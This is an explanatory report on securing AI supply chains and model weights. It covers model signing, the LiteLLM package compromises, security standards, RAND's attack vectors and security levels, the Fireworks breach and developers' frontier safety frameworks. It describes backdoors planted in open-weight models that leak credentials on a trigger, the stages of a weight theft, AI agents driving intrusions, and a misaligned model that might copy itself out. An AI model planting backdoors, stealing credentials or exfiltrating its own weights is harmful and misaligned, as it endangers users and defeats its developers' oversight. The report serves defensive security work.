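To sign a model, the developer calculates a hash of every file, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one number in the model has changed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a standard tool for signing models in April 2025.

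Microsoft and NVIDIA emphasise signing in a joint paper on open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced in October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Their advice is to "establish provenance before behavior". Before a model reaches a company, someone else may have fine-tuned it, merged it with another or compressed it. According to Help Net Security, the paper warns that such changes can weaken a model's safeguards without reducing its performance, so a buyer who tests only performance would not notice. If a model comes without a signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk, with an owner and a review date.

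But a valid signature shows only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, so a signed model can still contain a backdoor. Around the time of the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the researchers ran the model inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it leaked a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared.

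In a controlled experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall facts, changing only about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Both companies work on AI security and had full access to the weights, so their results show that the attack is possible but don't measure how many models on sharing sites already have a backdoor.

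If ProjectDiscovery had published its altered Qwen with its own signature, the signature would have been valid, and a careful user would have learned that the file did not come from Alibaba. But if the bad data had been in Alibaba's own training set, Alibaba would have signed the backdoored model in good faith, and the signature would not have revealed the backdoor.

Testing has the opposite weakness. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and repair tools based on a list of risks it drew up with Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses the same list for a safety index that checks responses to both harmful and legitimate requests. Tests like these can find a model whose safeguards have weakened, but they are unlikely to find a secret trigger.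 A trigger of four random words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of 10<sup>16</sup> phrases, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

A company that can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage from one. For example, it can deny a coding agent access to credentials so the agent can't leak them, and block its internet access so it can't send out any it does obtain.

### Two break-ins at LiteLLM

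Attackers got malicious versions of LiteLLM onto PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, twice in 2026. LiteLLM is a free program that lets an application use models from many AI companies through one connection, and it often holds its users' keys to all of those models. People download it about 23 million times a week, according to the security company Socket.

The March attack began when a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, another company's security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner to one approved version, so its release system ran the malicious one. The scanner ran in an environment that also held the passwords for publishing LiteLLM, and the attackers took them.

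On 24 March, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from whoever installed them. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, pointed out that installing the later version was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program ever used LiteLLM. LiteLLM's managers say the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours. The discrepancy matters to anyone checking their records for that day.

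One victim was Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that the company confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

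Much of this remains unconfirmed. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that Mercor declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data. Some reports suggested that the breach had exposed datasets made for AI developers and details of their secret projects. If so, the developers lost that information through a supplier's use of free third-party software. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) records that Meta stopped working with Mercor.

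The wider damage became apparent in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March theft and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Some domains may be linked by only one employee's login, so the total is not a count of breached companies.

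LiteLLM responded well to the March attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a new release system with isolated stages, which was in place by 30 March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists further measures, including signed images (ready-to-run copies of the program) and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish.

On 27 May, somebody at the company put a master key in a public code repository. Colleagues noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which relays the company's own investigation, an attacker used the master key on 10 October to get into an experimental system and found a token there with owner access to all of LiteLLM's code. The attacker used that access to obtain two engineers' tokens.

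Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could send customers daily fixes. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them. The rule was meant to require two people, but in practice it required only two tokens, so on 21 October the attacker was able to start a release with one stolen token and approve it with another. The system took its code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, and produced a malicious version with a genuine signature. LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the file.

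The security company Wiz estimated that people downloaded the malicious version of LiteLLM about 49,000 times in the 101 minutes before PyPI blocked it. At LiteLLM's average rate, there would have been about 230,000 downloads across all versions in that period, so perhaps a fifth were of the malicious one. Many of the others probably came from users who had pinned an older version. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

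Waiting a day before installing any new version would have avoided both attacks. Dholakia and Jaff had planned such a delay for LiteLLM's own suppliers after March. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and attackers can now use AI agents to work out from a published fix how to exploit the flaw it repairs. LiteLLM plans to distribute fixes for its most serious flaws privately before publishing them. That would help the organisations that get them early, but everyone else would still have to choose between installing quickly and waiting.

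Another option is to use less outside software. In May, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package that the French developer Mistral provides for accessing its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package.

### What the standards add

Companies can find plenty of guidance on protecting training data and the model supply chain, but it is scattered. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that existing frameworks each cover only part of the problem. Four of the better-known efforts are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, and they differ mainly in how specific they are.

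The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is the most practical for people who manage datasets. Much of it is ordinary advice to encrypt data, control access, verify hashes and delete securely. It also explains how poisoning reaches web datasets, and how data drift occurs when the world changes until the training data no longer matches it. Drift and poisoning can both make a model's answers worse, so a team that monitors for one has to be able to recognise the other.

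ETSI, a European standards body, announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard grew out of a British code of practice, and its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. It is more specific than most standards about records. Under it, developers who train on public data should record where and when they got it, and those who share a model should publish hashes of its components. It also treats retiring a model as a security task, since old weights may still contain private data.

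ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, resembles the ISO/IEC 27001 standard for security programmes, and auditors can certify a company against it. It covers AI management in general, including effects on the people a system makes decisions about, and calls for documented processes for acquiring data, checking its quality and recording its provenance. It covers attackers in much less detail, so a developer would want both certificates, or at least to do the work they require.

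One of NIST's two unfinished projects produces overlays, which are versions of its large catalogue of security controls adapted to particular situations. Five are planned, and NIST (2025) said the one for AI developers would connect the catalogue to existing guidance on secure development and misuse. NIST had hoped to publish the first public draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. By December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed an annotated outline from January as the latest document. The project was renamed in October, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

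The other project is a profile that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments closed in January 2026 and NIST held working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". According to *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence*, on the law blog Inside Privacy, the draft is likely to look familiar to anyone who already uses the framework.

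A lot of AI security guidance is familiar because it covers old practices under new names, but some of it includes work that ordinary security teams have never had to do.

| Control | Nearest ordinary practice |
|---|---|
| Screening training data for text that would teach a hidden behaviour | None. Antivirus software looks for harmful code, and poisoned text does nothing until a model learns from it |
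| Testing how much private data a model can recite | None. A database returns stored records to people with permission, while a model may repeat fragments to anyone |
| Tracing a deleted record into every checkpoint trained on it | None. Wiping the disk that held the record leaves the model unchanged |
| Model signing | Code signing, which software companies have used for decades |
| An "AI bill of materials" that lists a system's models, datasets and libraries | A software bill of materials |
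| Data provenance records | An asset inventory, plus the chain of custody that investigators keep for evidence |

Auditors can check the last three fairly easily, because they can verify whether a signature is valid and whether a list of components is complete. Screening, recitation tests and tracing have no agreed pass mark, so a developer can run all of them and report doing so without knowing whether 250 bad documents got into the training data.

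## How model weights can be stolen

A thief can target a finished model directly, whereas an attacker who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to train on it and may never learn whether the poison worked. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help a thief get a copy, in nine categories. Only five are specific to AI, and the rest would help someone steal almost any valuable file.

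| Category | What the attacker does | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploits software flaws, including zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about | Spies used four zero-days to get into the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky |
| Compromising existing credentials | Steals or guesses logins, or tricks people into giving them away | In 2012 hackers got into Dropbox with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn |
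| Undermining the access control system | Breaks the encryption or the system that checks identities | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for websites' identities, forged certificates and exposed hundreds of thousands of Iranians' Google accounts |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finds a badly configured server, a spare copy or a neglected way in | In 2017 attackers held nearly 23,000 databases to ransom because the owners had set no password |
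| AI-specific attacks | Exploits AI software, or reconstructs a model from its answers | Flaws in Ray, a program for running AI jobs, let attackers compromise models and steal computing time |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaches isolated networks, taps cables or picks up signals that equipment leaks | Over 15 years, 17 families of malware used USB devices to reach computers with no internet connection |
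| Unauthorised physical access | Breaks in, or steals or tampers with a device | A thief took a laptop holding records on millions of US veterans and service personnel |
| Supply chain attacks | Comes in through a supplier's product, code or staff | Attackers reached the retailer Target's customer data through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, threatens or plants staff, or abuses approved access | In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China |

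The Indian Express reports the Google conviction, and RAND documents the other cases. RAND lists the laptop under spare copies and the Target breach under stolen credentials, because the categories overlap considerably.

### How experts scored the attacks

The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were six government security specialists, six industry security experts, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists.

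For each suggested vector, the researchers looked for a real attack that had used it. When they found no public proof, they kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several said they knew of secret cases.

The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed in using the vector and bring the attacker closer to the weights. The experts assumed that the attacker was the one in the class who is best at that method, and that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. If a vector is meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the victim had that defence.

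The final scores are RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred, not calculated averages. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. The researchers also rejected any claim that a known attack contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not use a method they had already used.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about what the three weaker classes of attacker can do. They disagreed much more about states, physical break-ins, suppliers and spies. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions, and over bulk access to zero-days (unknown flaws). Bulk access matters because a defence that works against an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with fifty. Their opinions on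 whether someone could work out a model's weights from its answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Nearly all of them considered insiders a serious risk.

Eight attack vectors score 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that expects attacks only from criminals does not need to plan for those eight.

The scores do not give the probability of a whole theft, which usually takes several steps. Suppose a theft takes four steps, and any one method has a 50% chance of working at each. An attacker with one method per step succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5<sup>4</sup>). With three independent methods per step, the chance of getting past each step rises to 87.5%, and the chance of completing the theft to about 59%. These figures assume that the steps are independent, but real steps aren't. An attacker with one administrator's login might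 complete two steps at once, while a clumsy first attempt might alert the defenders to later ones.

A frontier developer should also have better security than the imaginary victim. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing attackers or deciding which methods to defend against first than for predicting whether a particular company's weights will be stolen.

### The stages of a theft

Most thefts over a network would go through the same four stages, whichever vectors the thief uses.

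| Stage | What the thief does | What a defender might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Uses a stolen login, a software flaw or a supplier's connection | A login from an unfamiliar place; a program that has never run there before |
| Wider access | Collects more credentials and finds out where the weights are | An account reading files unrelated to its owner's job; new accounts or keys |
| Reaching a copy | Opens a file of weights, or obtains the key that decrypts it | Somebody reading a whole checkpoint when no job needs it |
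| Moving it out | Sends the file over the network or carries out a disk | Heavy traffic to an unfamiliar address; a missing disk |

A recent attack on Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, shows how much an intruder can reach with working credentials. Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains open-weight models for other businesses, exposed an access key that Cursor had given it so that the two could share data. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the key opened a storage area holding records of programming sessions, mostly from 2025, and a few of those records contained credentials. The attacker used these to get into Cursor's internal tools and archived code, where they found more credentials.

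On 29 October 2026 the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. The tampered copy tried to install a backdoor for logging in to users' computers. According to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), up to 5,000 developers were exposed. This attacker targeted developers' computers, but someone looking for weights could have carried out the first two stages in much the same way.

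Stolen credentials make those stages hard to notice because the intruder looks like a permitted user. Uber, the ride-hailing company, also lost data through Fireworks, including the driving licence details of at least 16,236 drivers. Uber had alerts switched on in the affected storage area, but ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that none went off because the intruder used valid credentials and followed the usual routes for data.

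Moving the weights out is more conspicuous, but the time the defender has to respond depends on the speed of the connection. Copying two terabytes takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second and less than half an hour at 10 gigabits per second. A thief on a fast data-centre link could finish before an analyst has interpreted the alert. The thief has to go unnoticed for days if the link is slow, or for months if the file is sent in small pieces among ordinary traffic.

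Encrypting the weights gives a thief a second, much smaller target, the decryption key. Many experts think a side-channel attack carries too little data to ever leak a whole model, but it could leak the key. Network isolation can also fail. One expert told RAND that on classified networks with no intended link to the internet, unintended communication happened about 300 times a year.

### Forgotten copies and research machines

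A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will take whichever is easiest to reach. A developer's main store may have strict rules and constant monitoring, but there may also be backups, checkpoints left over from training, and temporary copies that researchers never deleted. The security team may not know about some of these copies, and so can't monitor them.

Uber and Microsoft both had backups that could be reached without defeating the main security system. Years before the Fireworks breach, attackers found backups of Uber's user databases in an environment with weaker protection than the live service. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, through an access token that granted more access than intended.

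Research machines that hold no weights are still a risk, because intruders can use them to reach other systems. The intruders who attacked the Sands casino company started with a poorly protected test server, where they found a senior systems engineer's credentials. Those credentials gave them access to the rest of the network. An AI developer's research environment offers similar opportunities, since researchers routinely install new software, change their tools and move large files. RAND also considers core AI software less secure than the software most engineers are used to, because teams build it quickly on components that nobody has audited.

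Some of the people with the widest access work outside research. Experts told the researchers that even in heavily protected systems, a few people in operations or legal departments may have "break glass" access, an emergency override that can include every encryption key. Staff in some of these departments know little about technology, which makes them easier to trick. An inventory that lists only a model's official copies and the researchers who use them would miss forgotten checkpoints and staff with emergency access.

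### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In 2024, RAND cited two irreversible leaks of model weights, neither of which began with a break-in. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it.

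Meta and Mistral chose to share the files, so stronger protection around their own servers would not have prevented the leaks. The recipients had permission to hold the weights but not to publish them. A developer that shares weights with customers or testers depends on the security and honesty of everyone who receives a copy.

These leaks also show how little time a developer has to react once a copy is public. They are much weaker evidence of how hard it would be for an outsider to steal a model that its developer had shared with nobody.

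### What intruders reached at Fireworks

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The breach at Fireworks is the closest thing to one since then.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks identified an intruder using its internal credentials. Uber's investigation dated the theft of its drivers' data to the next day, so identifying the intruder apparently did not stop the theft. On 9 October, Fireworks publicly reported that the intruder had reached secrets, such as keys and passwords, that some customers used in evaluation jobs. It said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

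A second intrusion followed on 23 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the next day the attackers used the provider to reach those machines and run their own job, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it detected and stopped this the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the attackers accessed tens of thousands of files.

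By 9 November Fireworks had revised its account and found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers, according to an update quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The notice that ITPro quotes refers to "incomplete model weights".

That phrase could describe checkpoints from unfinished training runs or fragments of files. A half-trained model may work fairly well, while half a file may not work at all. Access to the weights also doesn't prove that the intruders copied them. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that the breach compromised certain customers' model weights but omits the word "incomplete", which makes the loss sound more definite than in the company's own description.

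Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, so the affected models were probably customers' adapted versions of weights that anyone can download. Stealing such a model could still take months of a customer's work, or private data that the model had memorised. But even if the intruders copied everything they reached, the incident would not show that they could have stolen a frontier developer's best model.

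The attackers may not have wanted weights. Fireworks attributed the breach to a well-known criminal group and described it as "LLMjacking", in which thieves use or resell a victim's access to AI models. Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, has seen LLMjacking run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. A group that can sell access the same night has little reason to spend time downloading terabytes of half-trained weights.

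Fireworks' response suggests that it was worried about its training systems. According to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the notice, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, Fireworks suspended customers' self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets, and moved training jobs on one of its services to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. The summary also says that Fireworks has found no evidence of leaked prompts or model outputs from customers' ordinary use of its service.

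The known damage may still grow. Notion, which makes workplace software, learned of the intrusion from Fireworks on 2 November, and at first the loss seemed to involve only artificial test data. Four days later, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Fireworks warned that the loss might include real customer records. A report of "no evidence of access to models" in the first days after a breach may mean only that investigators haven't finished looking.

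### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside researchers say they have gained partial access to the systems of two frontier developers. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. The Indian Express reports that they also gained access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared code repository, which the company says holds no weights. OpenAI thanked the researchers for sharing their findings and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

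Three months later, Cathedral Systems broke into Anthropic. Cathedral stressed the Slack discussions of models, while Anthropic mentioned only business contacts and account records. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic said the data "included" those items, which does not rule out others. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters, whose story the newspaper carried, so little other information is available.

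Neither group is reported to have reached any weights. But both got in, and between them they reportedly found code and staff conversations that would be useful to a thief. Code can show how a company loads and stores its models, and staff conversations can reveal who has access to them and who is about to make another copy. Neither case shows how much further a thief with months to work would have got, or whether the companies would have noticed in time.

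### What the lack of known thefts shows

Nobody has publicly proved that an outsider broke into a frontier developer and took a leading model's weights. This is more reassuring if such thefts usually become public. If *p* is the prior probability that a theft has happened, and *q* is the chance that it would have come to light by now, then the probability after hearing nothing is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). For example, if *p* is 20%, hearing nothing lowers the probability to about 2% when *q* is 90%, but only to about 18% when *q* is 10%.

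The right value of *q* depends on the thief. Criminals often demand a ransom, publish samples or try to sell what they took, so a gang with a frontier model would probably attract attention. A state could secretly run the model on its own machines for years. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. In one case, Chinese hackers acquired a flaw known to the US National Security Agency and used it for at least four years before anyone discovered them.

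Developers may also keep a breach from the public, as OpenAI did with the 2023 intrusion into its internal forum. A company whose weights were stolen would have stronger reasons to stay silent, including the risk to its share price and the fear of helping other thieves find the same route.

Thefts may really be rare. The files are large, and a state that wants a model's abilities can try to copy them through the public interface at less risk, or bribe an employee for the methods. Still, the public record is decent evidence that criminals have not taken a frontier model, but weak evidence about whether the most capable states have.

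### How AI attackers change the scores

The scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. The clearest sign that they have is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which the company said an AI agent system drove "end to end". Combining several methods in one attack used to take a skilled team, but in one example from OpenAI, the model combined stolen credentials with zero-days to find a way to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

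Hacktron's team had three researchers, whereas the OC3 class assumes ten experienced professionals working for months. The three were skilled and had a good model, and this is only one case. But together with the novices who solved hacking exercises with an AI agent, it suggests that the 2024 scores for OC1 to OC3 are now too low in the categories that mostly involve software and logins. It is unclear how much too low they are, because developers can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

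AI also helps thieves find weights faster once they are inside a company's systems. OpenAI's main code repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, according to The Indian Express, but agents can now sift through that much material. Companies can no longer assume that attackers will lack the patience to read their old code and chat messages.

The scores for physical break-ins and human spies have probably changed less. An agent can write a convincing message to an employee, but a person still has to carry the disk out of the building. AI also can't make the weights much smaller without making the model worse, so a thief working over the network still has to get terabytes out undetected, although an agent can send them in small pieces for months at very little cost.

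## Security levels for model weights and what developers have reached

RAND used its scores for attackers to place each protective measure in the lowest security level whose attackers have a realistic chance of carrying out the attack it is meant to stop. Those chances vary widely. In an example from RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's AI software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. Measures against attacks that only states can carry out therefore first appear in SL4 or SL5.

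### What each level adds

| Level | Should withstand | Measures that mark the step up |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers firing at random | Login with a second factor; a log of who opens sensitive files; standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; tracking of every copy; security reviews by outsiders |
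| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; chips that keep data encrypted during processing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

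The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system needs everything in SL1 to SL3 as well. RAND also warns that spending more to defend against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, such as a forgotten checkpoint on a research server.

SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, the company must assume that an attacker may already work there and have a working login. Defenses built on that assumption also help against outsiders who steal a login.

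The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Letting people use the model through restricted software eases this conflict because fewer of them then need access to the weights file itself.

At SL4, a company builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software, which may mean changing how it sets up data centres. At this level, the security team also needs the power to refuse other departments' requests, and the company should vet its investors. For SL5, RAND recommends bodyguards or similar protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because nobody knew how to meet its requirements while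 serving customers over the internet.

The levels apply to systems, so one company can have systems at several levels. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. A developer might protect a model at SL3 in its own data centre while a customer's copy is protected only at SL2. A claim that a company "is at SL3" therefore means little unless it specifies the model and where it is held.

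Most general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. That works well enough when a company bears most of the losses from a breach, but theft of a dangerous model could harm people who had no say in the company's decisions. RAND wanted governments and developers to have a common way to discuss how much protection is enough.

### From levels to checkable controls

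RAND offered the 2024 levels as guidance and said they should not be part of a compliance regime. Parts of them would also have been hard to audit. For example, one SL4 measure is "significant investment in advanced security systems", which two auditors could judge quite differently.

Two later projects are more precise. Both adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, in which many entries leave blanks for the organisation to fill in. One entry requires interlocking double doors at locations that the organisation chooses. The draft standard for SL5, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires them at every entrance to and exit from a protected zone, which an auditor can check by walking around the building.

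RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) contains 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that criminals or insiders could feasibly use. RAND designed the controls so that a company could phase them in over six to 12 months. A company with none in place would have to add between five and ten a week. Frontier developers would all have fewer to add, since the lower levels consist largely of ordinary good practice, but finishing in six months would still take a large team and the cooperation of the engineers whose systems would change.

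The SL5 standard has far fewer controls, 43 in ten families, because the first version covers only what takes years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and aims to make it possible for developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under its plan, a company would have the buildings, chips and staff ready, run at a lower level in the meantime, and switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgements include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's CISO, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, among the contributors, but this does not mean that either endorses it.

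Developers would do their most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in even more isolated "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, so researchers would run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. Moving a large file between enclaves would mean carrying an encrypted disk, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

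The draft's building requirements draw on the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, shielded against radio signals, with no windows except where safety codes require them. At least two people with the highest of five internal clearances must be present at all times. The draft covers construction first because a company can't add much of this to a finished data centre.

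Getting suitable AI chips would take just as long, because developers would have to influence a chip's design years before they could buy it. The draft calls for chips that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on that computer's main processor for some of this protection. Commercial chip makers also don't usually plan for an attacker with physical access.

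Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough to counter a foreign intelligence service. They require a company to hold all outside data in a separate area until it has been screened for poisoning and similar attacks, but concede that current screening does not work against sophisticated attackers. They treat a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider that might try to copy itself to outside systems. The first version has no measures specifically for this threat, though many of its defences against states would help.

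SL5 may be closer for data centres that only run finished models. RAND argued in August 2026 that such centres could be built to SL5 with proven technology. This is largely consistent with its 2024 verdict, because the new design gives up much of what a commercial service needs. The sites would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

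### What companies have promised

Developers have their own documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that match capabilities to protections. The table summarises what five companies said about weights in their 2025 versions: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

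| Company | Trigger | Protection | Exclusion or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | The ASL-3 standard, meant to stop most attackers | Excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten groups with state-level resources, and some insiders |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI | A "High" set of security controls; at the next threshold, "Critical", a halt to development until suitable controls exist | Could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
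| Google DeepMind | Several thresholds for misuse and for AI that does AI research | RAND's SL2 for help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, SL4 for one that could automate it | Presented as recommendations |
| Meta | A model that would uniquely enable one of a list of catastrophes | Access for a small group only, with protection against theft | At the highest risk, only as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
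| xAI | No separate trigger for weight security | Protection against a motivated attacker who is not a state | Leaves out states |

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require the standard, but could no longer rule that out. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 differed from RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. Days before the release, Anthropic had widened ASL-3's exclusion for insiders to cover people who could request lasting access to systems that process the weights. That might be many employees, and a hacker who compromised one of them would gain the same opportunities. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

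In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which is built around public roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, so falling behind on security would no longer by itself oblige Anthropic to stop.

Only Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to RAND's levels, which makes its document the easiest to compare with the others' actual security. It is also the least binding of the more detailed documents. The company argued that strong security at one developer has limited value to society if others with similar models do not follow. That argument is true but incomplete, and every developer can use it to justify waiting.

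### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published the score, supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

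Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve considerably by adopting their competitors' commitments. Protection of weights falls under "risk treatment", where the median was 21%, but that category also includes safeguards against misuse, so none of these figures measures security alone.

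The companies scored lowest on internal oversight. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, with Anthropic far ahead at 75%. In many documents, companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have broken a commitment.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They checked whether each commitment existed, without judging how well it would work. Their standard came from a framework that one of the team, Siméon Campos, had helped write, and a young industry was always likely to score badly against aviation. The low totals are therefore less informative than the finding that auditors were missing. The scores also predate Anthropic's version 3.0.

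### Which levels developers have reached

In 2024 RAND recommended that developers prioritise seven measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and running programmes to catch malicious insiders. It found none in wide use but thought all were feasible within a year. More recent assessments put the leading companies around SL3.

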